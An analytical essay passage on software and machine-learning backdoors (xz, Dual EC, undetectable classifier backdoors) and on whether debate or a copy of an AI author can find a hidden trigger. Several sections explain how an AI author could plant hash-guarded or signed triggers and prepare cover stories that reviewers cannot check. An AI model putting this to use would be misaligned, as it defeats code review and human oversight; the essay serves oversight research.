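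MD5's serious weaknesses mostly help people construct two inputs with the same hash, not find an input that matches a hash somebody else has chosen. *On Gauss* (2012), a post on a cryptography blog, predicts that a break would come from an exhaustive search of folder names, or from luck. A commenter on the post estimated that each guess took about 5 milliseconds on an ordinary PC. If each of the two names were on a list of a million likely names, there would be a trillion pairs to try. Trying them all would take one such PC about 158 years, or a thousand of them about two months.

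Kaspersky's analysts failed to decrypt the payload and asked the public for help. Nobody appears to have decrypted it since. A well-funded team with the right lists of folder names should have been able to afford the search, so the target's folder names are probably unusual.

### A backdoor that obeys only a key holder

If somebody records the company's traffic when the author sends the number that activates a hash-guarded trigger, they can send it again, either to get in or to prove that the backdoor exists. Digital signatures reduce this risk. The author creates a pair of keys, keeps the signing key secret and puts the matching verification key in the program, which then obeys any message with a valid signature. A reader who extracts the verification key can check signatures but cannot make them, and somebody who records a signed message can at most replay that one message.

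The backdoor in the compression tool xz had a trigger of this kind. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reports that the backdoor was in versions 5.6.0, released in late February 2024, and 5.6.1, released on 9 March. Most of the malicious code was in two compressed files disguised as test data. People who downloaded the official release packages got the compromised program, but those who looked through the project's online repository saw nothing wrong.

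SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote machine, and on some Linux systems its server loads xz's library. The backdoor intercepted the server's check of an incoming key, looked for a command hidden inside the key, and ran the command if it carried the attacker's signature. The signature also covered the server's identity, so a command recorded on one machine would not work on another. For everyone else, the server accepted and refused logins as usual.

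Security researchers could not forge the signature, so they demonstrated the backdoor by replacing the verification key in a copy of the library with their own. They could then run commands on a test server. A reviewer could test the access check the same way, by replacing `STORED` with the hash of a number they know. This proves what the code does for someone who holds the secret, but not that anyone does.

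Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer, discovered the xz backdoor without finding its trigger. He said he was not a security analyst, according to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reported noticing errors from a memory-checking tool and SSH logins that used a lot of processor time. The backdoor added about half a second to everyone's logins because it searched memory for the functions it needed to hijack. The signature protected the trigger but didn't hide the time taken to run the rest of the code.

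### Dual EC and the secret relation between two constants

In 2006 the US standards agency NIST approved a random number generator called Dual EC. Programs use such generators to create encryption keys, so the outputs must be unpredictable. Dual EC uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Adding two points on the curve gives a third, and sP means P added to itself s times. Computing sP is fast even for an enormous s, but recovering s from P and sP is a well-known hard problem. The best published method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on a curve of the size most users chose.

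The generator keeps a secret number s, called its state. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes sP and takes the horizontal coordinate of that point as its new s.
2. It computes sQ with the new s, drops the first 16 bits of the horizontal coordinate and outputs the rest.

Now suppose somebody knows a number e for which P = eQ. They see one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so get a short list of candidates for the point sQ. They multiply each candidate by e. For the correct one,

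> e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

and the horizontal coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The next output shows which candidate was right. From then on, they can predict everything the generator produces, including other people's keys.

Whoever chooses the constants can pick e first and then quickly calculate one point from the other. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had planted a backdoor in the standard. NIST then advised against using Dual EC and later withdrew it.

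Dual EC is a borderline case of a backdoor, because no input makes the program produce a visibly wrong output. Its numbers are specified to be unpredictable, and the program violates that specification only if somebody knows e. The number e exists even if the points were chosen honestly, so its existence doesn't prove that anyone knows it. Nobody has published e. Anyone could check a published value with a single multiplication, and a correct one would prove that whoever published it could predict the generator.

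A different attacker can also use the same code if somebody changes one constant. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered its firewall software, and outside researchers found that the changes included a new value for Q. An honest designer can avoid suspicion by deriving Q from the hash of a public phrase, which leaves no practical way to choose e in advance.

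### Undetectable backdoors in trained programs

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved theorems about such backdoors in classifiers, which are programs that a computer learns from examples. They imagine that a bank pays a company, Snoogle, to train a program that approves or refuses loans. Snoogle wants to sell approvals, so it would tell a customer to change a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, and the program would then approve the loan.

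Their black-box result uses a signature. Let h be an honest classifier that outputs 1 or −1. Treat each application as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y and a string σ long enough to hold a signature. Snoogle delivers a program that outputs

> (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

Snoogle can take any application, set y to get the answer it wants and write the signature into σ. A bank that can only run the program cannot distinguish it from h, because that would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, since cryptographers know how to build signatures from any one-way function.

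The theorem covers more than black-box testing, because even a bank that reads the whole program cannot find an input on which the program differs from h. A competitor who sees many of Snoogle's altered applications still cannot make a new one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. But the bank can see the signature check in the program, so it can tell that something is wrong.

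Their white-box result hides the backdoor even from a bank that has every number in the program and all the training data. It applies to a classifier of the form

> h(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random from a bell-shaped distribution and then learns the weights wᵢ from the data. Snoogle does the same but draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution. It picks a secret vector k and chooses the distribution so that gᵢ · k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application therefore shifts every cosine by about half a cycle and reverses its sign, so the sum changes sign and the decision flips.

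The bank would have to notice that the vectors line up in one secret direction among a great many to detect this. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar problems. The researchers also give a second construction, based on a different problem, for another simple kind of network.

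Only the random numbers are rigged, as in Dual EC. Snoogle could even prove to the bank that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. But anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to recover k, then use k on any other application. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and undetectable to a white-box reader.

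These white-box proofs cover simple networks in which one layer of random numbers stays fixed, whereas training adjusts every layer in most modern networks. Such a backdoor would also be harder to hide in ordinary source code, because the thousands of random-looking numbers that are normal in a trained classifier would be conspicuous in an access check.

The way an attacker plants a backdoor also limits what cryptography can hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can plant a prompt cue in a model only by labelling training examples as containing the cue or not. The training procedure has to learn the cue from those labels, so a defender with an equal number of similar labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a cue that is too hard for such a defender to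 learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the secret key was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The defender would still have to get the examples, which may be difficult if the cue is rare. The theorem also doesn't restrict the programs that a model writes, so a model with an easily learned cue could respond to it by writing an access check with a hash-guarded trigger.

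### A game in which the defender receives the trigger

If nobody can find the trigger, a defender might still hope to recognise it when an attacker uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game. It uses a class of functions, such as all programs up to a certain size, that answer 0 or 1. The game has four steps:

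1. The attacker chooses an original function f from the class and a distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but it may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the distribution.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

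The defender gets the function's complete code and can run it on any input. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class counts as defendable if the defender can win almost every time, whatever the attacker does.

The trigger has to be random because the defender would otherwise have no chance even in very simple cases. Suppose each program in the class admits exactly one request number and the attacker knows x* before choosing f. The attacker can choose an original program f that admits only x* and a backdoored program f* that admits only some other random number, and so wrongly refuses x*. Whether the defender is given f or f*, it sees a program that admits one random number and an unrelated input that the program refuses, so it cannot tell the two cases apart. The attacker has in effect removed a backdoor from f and called the result f*. Drawing the trigger after the attacker has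 committed to f prevents this.

Real attackers choose their triggers rather than drawing them at random. This strengthens the game's negative results, because a class that nobody can defend against a random trigger is no easier to defend when the attacker has more freedom. The positive results are weaker, since they may fail against an attacker who designs the program and the trigger together.

### Which classes the defender can protect

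For a defender with unlimited computing power, the answer depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. It is the largest number d for which there are d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, with a function for each of the 2ᵈ combinations of 0s and 1s. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

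> max(½, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Defence is therefore reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender learns what a normal function in the class would do. It runs the function it received on a limited number of random inputs, uses the results to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor. Each prediction must use enough samples to be good, but few enough to avoid the inputs the attacker changed. With d = 1,000 and ε of one in a billion, each prediction can use about 200 million samples. Given enough repetitions, the chance of a wrong verdict is then at most about 1 in 67,000.

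The attacker's method shows why the threshold is near 1/d. The attacker takes d inputs that the class can label freely, labels each at random, and then reverses the trigger's label. The result is another random labelling, so the defender learns nothing from it.

Almost any ordinary program is on the defender's side of this threshold. A class of functions that each fit in 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, has a VC dimension of at most 80,000. A trigger that affects one input in 2⁶⁴ is far rarer than one in 80,000, so a defender could in principle recognise a random trigger in a program of that size. The obstacle is computation, because the general method needs exponential time.

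Some classes have faster methods. Christiano and colleagues show that if a computer can learn the functions in a class efficiently from examples, it can also defend the class efficiently. They also show that defence is sometimes easier than learning. Their most natural example is the decision tree, a program that checks one bit of the input at a time, follows the branch for that bit's value and outputs the label at the end.

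Their defence counts how many tests the tree applies to the suspicious input and reports a backdoor if there are too many. To see why this works, suppose the original tree applies a tests to the trigger and the backdoored tree applies b. At least a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of random inputs give the same results as the trigger on all those tests, and so get the same wrong output. If the trees differ on only one input in 2⁶⁴, a + b must therefore be at least 64.

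Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 endpoints. A random input reaches an endpoint 32 or more questions deep with probability at most 1,000/2³², or about one in 4 million. The trigger was random when the attacker chose the original tree, so *a* is almost certainly below 32 and *b* is above it. The defender can use 32 questions as the limit and will almost never be wrong.

This proof assumes that normal inputs are uniformly random, which is often false in practice. If the original access check were written as a decision tree, the tree would have to confirm all 64 bits of the planted number, so the defence would flag it. But the tree would also have to confirm all 64 bits of every approved number, so the defence would flag the company's real customers too.

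Nor does the idea carry over easily to other programs. Thomas Read found a formula for which a similar check fails. Take n input bits, and let the original function be 1 when the last two bits are both 1. Read's formula agrees with it on every input except the one with all 1s followed by a final 0:

> (…((x₁ ∨ xₙx₂)x₂ ∨ xₙx₃)x₃ ∨ … ∨ xₙxₙ₋₁)xₙ₋₁

Here ∨ means "or", and two terms side by side mean "and". On random inputs, every step of this formula receives every possible combination of values at least one time in eight, so a check for steps that receive an unusual combination when the formula runs on the trigger would find none. Simplifying the formula exposes the trigger, which suggests a possible defence, but nobody has a method of simplifying every program in this way.

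### Why general programs have no efficient defence

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for general programs, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. They state the result for circuits, which can represent any program with a fixed input size and running time. The proof uses two cryptographic tools.

The first is a puncturable pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function F uses a secret key K to assign each input x a bit F(K, x) that looks random to anyone without the key. If the function is puncturable, the holder of K can also make a punctured key, which gives the correct bit for every input except one chosen input. Someone with only the punctured key cannot predict the bit for that input. Cryptographers can build puncturable pseudorandom functions from any one-way function.

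The second tool is an indistinguishability obfuscator, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell from the obfuscated version which one was obfuscated. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed one in 2021 from well-studied assumptions.

The attacker picks a random key K and uses the obfuscated program for F(K, x) as the original function f. After seeing the trigger x*, the attacker makes a key punctured at x* and obfuscates this program to get f*:

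> If x is x*, output the opposite of F(K, x*). Otherwise, use the punctured key to output F(K, x).

The two functions differ only at x*. To show that the defender cannot tell the cases apart, the proof changes one into the other in three steps, none of which an efficient defender would notice:

1. Start with f and a random input. Replace the input with x*. Since x* is also random and f does not depend on it, nothing has changed.
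2. Replace f with an obfuscated program that uses the punctured key and has the correct bit for x* written in. It gives the same output as f on every input, so the obfuscator guarantees that the defender cannot see the difference.
3. Replace the correct bit with its opposite, which gives f*. The punctured key reveals nothing about which bit is correct, and both look like coin tosses. A defender who noticed this change could predict the missing bit, which the pseudorandom function rules out.

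If the defender could distinguish the first case from the last, it would have to notice at least one of these steps.

The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works on every program, but one could still work on typical programs. The published obfuscators have been far too slow for everyday software. The attacker's program is also unusual because its correct output is supposed to look random.

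### When a trigger is not a witness

The defender in this proof has the whole program and the triggering input, and still cannot tell that anything is wrong. With the access check, the same evidence proves the fault, because anyone can look up the number in the register. The defender in the proof has no such reference, because the program outputs a 0 or a 1 and only somebody with the key K knows which is right. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who had K could easily detect the trigger by computing F(K, x*) and seeing that the program outputs the opposite.

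A trigger is therefore a witness only if somebody can work out the correct output. If the program scores loan applications, a critic can show the bank the triggering application, but the bank may reply that the approval looks reasonable. A pair of inputs can help, as with Meacham's redaction program. If two applications differ only in the last digits of the amount, and one is refused while the other is approved, that is good evidence of a fault even if nobody knows which decision was right.

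A critic who supplies a reliable way to calculate the right answer would also convince the bank. For some programs, that means solving the original problem again by an independent method, which can take as much work as writing the program did.

### Hardness assumptions after the AI results of 2026

These guarantees all assume that certain problems are hard, and during 2026 AI models found new attacks on some of those problems. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. This reduced the work needed to recover a secret key for the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but its designers then withdrew it. If a backdoor had been protected with the smallest test version, someone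 reading the code could now recover the signing key within hours on one server.

The white-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues relies on lattices, which Anthropic's models also attacked. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. The algorithm would need vastly more computation than earlier attacks to break NIST's current standards. Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better attack of any kind on lattices without that structure. Goldwasser and colleagues use these unstructured lattices, and some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the theoretical case for them, so the security of the backdoor is, if anything, better supported than before.

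It is less clear how secure elliptic curves are. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that both had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, which they said were not an immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), nobody has publicly named the affected standards or said whether the findings break them or only weaken them. If elliptic curves are affected, the xz attacker's signing key and the secret number in Dual EC could become easier to find.

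Hash-guarded triggers look safe for now. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. One of these standards, SLH-DSA, is a signature scheme that relies only on hash functions such as SHA-256, so a practical way to invert those functions would break it. A backdoor author worried about elliptic curves could use SLH-DSA for signed triggers.

The refutations of the exponential time hypothesis by Anthropic, in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and by OpenAI did little damage to any of this, because one-way functions only need to be hard to invert in polynomial time. Known constructions of obfuscators need a stronger assumption, typically that attacks take at least 2^(n^ε) time for some small ε > 0, and the new algorithms are still slower than that. However, the construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai also relies on elliptic curves, so the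 undisclosed findings could affect it.

A proof that P equals NP would rule out one-way functions in the theoretical sense. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the practical effect would still depend on how efficiently someone could solve NP problems. A fast enough method would let anyone reading the access check recover the trigger from `STORED`.

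Hardness assumptions can make the trigger infeasible to find, but they don't hide the code that checks for it. An access check has no obvious reason to hash a request number and compare the result with an unexplained constant, so a reviewer may reject those two lines without finding the number that satisfies them.

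## Whether a critic as capable as the author can find the flaw

A reviewer who rejects a program because of an unexplained hash avoids a risk without proving that it was real. Proving it would require finding a trigger, an input that activates the backdoor. Whether a critic can practically search for one depends on how the effort compares with that of writing the program correctly and that of checking a trigger somebody has already found.

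The nineteen-digit number is plainly visible in the original access check, so a reader finds the trigger in seconds, while a programmer might need an hour to write the program, including the code that loads the register. The reader only has to notice a line that doesn't belong, which takes less skill than writing the program.

Finding a subtle fault in an algorithm can take as much work as writing the program. Suppose a delivery firm orders a program to find the shortest round trip through 30 stops. There are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible trips, too many to try, so the program builds each trip stop by stop and abandons it once it cannot beat the best complete trip so far. To check this, the program estimates the least distance that the remaining stops could add. This method finds the shortest trip as long as the estimate is never too high. But the author has written an estimate that is slightly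 too high for certain layouts of stops. On those layouts, the program discards the shortest trip and returns one that is 2% longer and goes past a petrol station the author owns.

Suppose a program plans routes through 30 stops using an estimate that is invalid for some layouts, so it sometimes misses a shorter trip. Every trip it returns still visits all 30 stops and looks sensible on a map. To find the flaw, a critic could work out when the estimate is valid, which requires understanding the problem about as well as the author did. The critic could also write another route planner and compare the two on many lists of stops. Either way, the critic more or less solves the task again, and must also search for a bad layout if they are rare. But once the critic finds a list of stops with a shorter trip than the one the program returned, anyone can confirm the flaw by adding up the 30 distances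 in each trip and comparing the totals.

With the hash-guarded access check, the cost of finding the trigger has nothing to do with the cost of writing the program:

| Program and fault | Writing it correctly | Finding a trigger | Checking a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access check with the number in plain sight | About an hour | Seconds | One run and one lookup |
| Route planner whose estimate is sometimes too high | Perhaps two weeks | As long as writing it again, or longer | Adding up two trips |
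| Access check with the number behind a hash | About an hour | Up to 2¹²⁸ guesses | One run and one lookup |

The working times are guesses, but inverting the hash would still be infeasible if they were wrong by a factor of a thousand. A more skilful critic will find the route planner's fault sooner, but will have no advantage with the hash unless it can invert SHA-256.

### The oracle problem

Checking takes little effort in all these examples because somebody can tell a wrong output from a right one. Software testers call a means of doing this an oracle, and they call the lack of one the oracle problem.

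Sorting is much easier to check than to do. Putting a million numbers in order takes about 20 million comparisons, while confirming that a list is in order takes 999,999. (The checker must also confirm that the output contains the same numbers as the input, since a list of a million zeros would pass the order check.) *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a more extreme example. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. The same post notes that checking takes about as much work as producing the answer when the checker has to retrace the steps.

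A shorter trip proves that the route planner's output was wrong. If nobody produces one, the output may or may not be the shortest, and there is no known short proof that would always settle the question.

A simulation's answer can be harder to check. A program might calculate how far a bridge bends in a storm, using a million small time steps, and answer 41 centimetres. An engineer who suspects that the right answer is 38 can write and run a separate simulation. If the two disagree, the engineer can't tell which answer is better just by comparing them, as is possible with the lengths of two trips. Some partial checks are easy. For example, if the bridge is symmetrical, mirroring the wind should mirror the bending. But an author who knows about such a check can design the fault to pass it.

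*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Instagram as an example of work that takes a team years but is quick to verify. A quick inspection can confirm that the photos load, but a website containing the backdoored access check would pass the same inspection, because the inspector would see only what the program does for ordinary visitors.

### Debate between equals

The alignment researcher Jan Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that deciding whether a reported bug is real would be much easier for people than finding it, so another AI model should look for the bugs. If the model that wrote the code is more capable than any human, the obvious candidate is a copy of that model.

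*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) developed this idea into a general method. Two AI agents play a zero-sum game in which they answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. The method relies on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

"AI Safety via Debate" analyzes how much debate could help a weak judge by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and giving the agents unlimited computing power. A judge that checks a single answer can settle questions in NP. If an opponent may reply once, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that every y passes the check?" When x is a program and y an input, this asks whether a correct program exists. The author wins by supplying one, and the critic wins by naming a trigger,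 an input that makes the program fail. With polynomially many turns, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

The longer debates partly solve the oracle problem. If the author and critic disagree about the bridge, the author gives the state of the simulated bridge after half a million steps. The critic says which half of the calculation contains an error, and the author then gives the state at the midpoint of that half. After about 20 rounds of this, the disagreement is down to a single step, which the judge can check. The critic still has to run the whole simulation to know which half is wrong, but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues warn that this fails for simulations with random noise, because a dishonest author can choose noise that makes each step plausible but the final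 result extremely unlikely.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. Two agents who could see the digit took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that could see nothing else. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This shows that competition between agents can select good evidence for a weak judge. However, the honest agent already had the whole image and did not have to search for anything.

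The theorem leaves out the search. An agent with unlimited computing power would find the number behind the hash by trying every possible number. Irving and colleagues recognise that a much stronger agent might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute, and they suggest using the same weights for both agents. That equalises their skill, but both can still be unable to find a flaw.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

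In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A critic can know that an argument is flawed without being able to find the flaw. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false. But to always identify which one as the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range, the honest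 debater would have to be able to factor the number.

A similar trick works for any false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, and only someone who knows whether A is true can tell which. The debater then defends each of them in the same way, using new statements. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks a thousand of them at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding the false one.

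The claim that the access check is right on all 2⁶⁴ inputs can be split up in the same way. An author can halve the range of inputs 64 times, and each time a critic who distrusts the program has to say which half contains the trigger.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only the conclusions that the debaters could verify. They didn't think the RSA example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater can point out that looking for an error in a short proof is much easier than looking for a factor. But they saw no similar way to tell honest from dishonest arguments in the physics debates, where honest explanations could also be long and depend on every step.

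### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to locate the flaw. One agent, the prover, makes a claim, and the other, the estimator, says how likely it is to be true. They then proceed as follows:

1. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
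3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim, until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge.

At each level, the prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and the estimator loses the same amount. Suppose a dishonest prover has hidden one false subclaim among ten and does not know which it is. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats the trick at the next level, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so obfuscation earns the prover very little.

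Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every dishonest prover there is an estimator that keeps its average reward low while using only moderately more computation. They also prove that an honest prover can always earn a certain minimum, but only if it can answer all of its own subclaims and has a stable argument. An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the main claim. "Most studies find that this drug works" is stable when two thirds of them do, because no single bad study can overturn it. (The paper's first version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. A corrected version appeared in July 2026, with three new authors who had found and fixed the error.)

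"This program has no fault" is much less stable, because one false subclaim overturns it. The theorem measures stability with a number ρ, the largest factor by which errors in the subclaims can grow in the claim above them. After d levels of splitting, it guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of only

> 1/ρᵈ⁺¹

If the prover halves the access check's inputs 64 times, ρ is 2 and d is 64, so the guaranteed reward is 1/2⁶⁵ out of a maximum of 1, which is too small for any training process to detect. An honest author needs a better argument, such as that the clean access check only returns the result of the lookup.

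If the author has no such argument, the estimator can give the program a low probability of being correct, and the author gains nothing by submitting it. The protocol therefore puts pressure on authors to write programs they can defend, but it doesn't find triggers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an author who has to supply so many tests that the reviewer need not rely on any one of them. That should work well for ordinary bugs, but no practical set of tests can rule out a single trigger among 2⁶⁴ inputs.

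Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which summarizes the first version. She praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She had always thought the hard part was accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, since a judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting both.

The theorem also shows only that a good estimator exists. The construction in the proof consults the correct answers at every step, which would take exponential computing power, so in practice somebody has to train an estimator and hope that it learns the right strategy. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with two copies of a 1-billion-parameter language model, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The agents either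 exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into saying nothing informative. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can learn, and argue that larger models alone would not fix it. That is hard to establish with a model so small that, before training, it sometimes failed to give a valid probability.

### Is checking easier than writing?

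Leike's proposal and the debate method both assume that checking work is easier than producing it. The researcher John Wentworth disputes this in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argues that people get the idea from problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check, so these problems don't show that checking is easier in general. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can tell whether an arbitrary program halts.

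One commenter replied that a customer doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program. Someone who asks for a program that halts, and receives one that halts only if arithmetic contains a contradiction, can send it back and ask for another. The commenter agreed that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, but said this is because the attacker can concentrate on one spot while the defender has to cover everything. Once a critic points to the spot, the problem is usually easy to confirm. The commenter had looked at faults from the Underhanded C Contest and found them easy to recognise once explained, and asked for an example of a vulnerability that remains hard to confirm.

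Wentworth's side answered that people would rarely notice such examples even if they were common. The commenter countered that software can be tested independently, because a critic whose reasoning nobody can follow can still prove the flaw exists by attacking the system.

The commenter and Wentworth are mostly arguing about different tasks. Checking a trigger is easy wherever there is an oracle, as the commenter says, but Wentworth is right that finding a trigger, or showing that none exists, can be far harder than writing the program. Another participant asked how a cycle of AI reports and repairs could ever justify believing that the code is now correct, and nobody in the thread really answered. The obfuscated program in the theorem of Christiano and colleagues is not one that anybody would request for ordinary work, but it would qualify as the missing example, since a defender who has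 its trigger still can't tell that the output is wrong.

The advice to send back anything unclear works well for an access check, which can be written in three obviously correct lines. It is less useful for a route planner, because every fast one relies on shortcuts that take effort to verify.

### Shared skill without shared secrets

Another comment on Wentworth's post describes a limit on using a copy of the author to check a solution. If the author produced the solution with a simple procedure, the copy can run the same procedure and see whether it gives the same solution. But if the procedure used N random bits, the copy has 2ᴺ possibilities to try.

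A copy of an AI author has the same weights, and therefore the same tricks and habits. If the author made up its trigger, the copy can use those habits to narrow the search for it. Suppose that a model inventing a nineteen-digit number effectively chooses each digit from four equally likely ones, and that the copy can work out which four. That leaves 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, candidates. A computer testing a billion per second can try them all in under five minutes, even if the program stores only a hash of the trigger. If the author instead took 128 bits from the operating system's random number generator, every value is equally likely, and being a copy gives no advantage in guessing the trigger.

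Prover-estimator debate has the same limit. A commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the two must be similar models, and that the estimator must also be able to see the prover's reasoning or its context (the text the prover can read while it works). He thinks the prover should not be able to hide anything under those conditions, but he doesn't expect the approach to work without some guarantee that the estimator knows what the prover knows.

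A complete record of the author's work would let a critic defeat many hash-guarded triggers. An author who wants to use the trigger later has to keep it somewhere, such as in its context, a file or a message to an accomplice, and the critic can look it up there, however random it is. A signed trigger like the one in xz is different, because the program needs only the verification key. An outsider could give that key to the author and never reveal the signing key. The record might then show that the author planted a backdoor, but the critic still could not activate it.

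### Questioning the author

A critic can also ask the author about the program. Barnes and Christiano added a form of cross-examination to debate to stop dishonest debaters from making vague statements and deciding later what they meant. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know what has been said since. The debater must therefore settle the details in advance or risk contradicting itself. Human debaters can't be copied, so one substitute Barnes and Christiano proposed was a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

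Applied to code, this would mean saving the author's state when it finishes the program. A reviewer could then ask several copies, separately, what `STORED` is for, who is supposed to send the matching number, and what the program should output on a particular input. If the author had not prepared a story, the copies might well invent different ones. If it had, for example that `STORED` protects an emergency code for the support team, the reviewer could check with the support team.

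Questioning the author takes far less work than searching for the trigger, but the results are less reliable. Consistent answers do not prove that a program is clean, since a careful author can prepare a story that outsiders cannot check. A model with a planted prompt cue may also be unable to explain why it wrote a line. Even a confession remains unproven until it comes with a trigger.

### Blind spots within a model family

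A model can be good at writing code without being equally good at criticising it. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI studied this gap in 2022, using models that wrote and criticised summaries of text. Their results suggested that even large models could have relevant knowledge that they did not express in their critiques. This is a reason to measure the gap in today's coding models, but it cannot be used to estimate the gap's size because the models studied are several generations old and were working with summaries rather than code.

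A copy may also overlook the same things as the author. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that coding agents should replace compulsory human review for most software changes. He concedes that when one family of models both writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may fail to flag the kinds of vulnerability that the writer tends to produce, but he does not measure this risk. He proposes using specialised security models and requiring agreement among several independent agents, possibly based on different models.

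How much a second reviewer helps depends on how closely its blind spots match the first's. If each reviewer misses 30% of faults and their misses are independent, only 9% of faults get past both. If the second misses exactly the same faults as the first, 30% get past both and the second review adds nothing. The small overlap between models in Echo's study suggests that a different model can add a good deal. But some of the difference between models may be due to chance, and a second run of the same model might also have found more faults.

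Shared blind spots are a greater problem when the flaw is deliberate, because an author that expects a copy of itself as the reviewer can check whether it would catch the flaw in each draft. The copy is still better than a reviewer from another model family at guessing a trigger that the author made up, so a customer who can afford both has reason to use the copy to guess triggers and the other reviewer to look for flaws the copy might miss.

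## Catching a backdoor by reading the code, without its trigger

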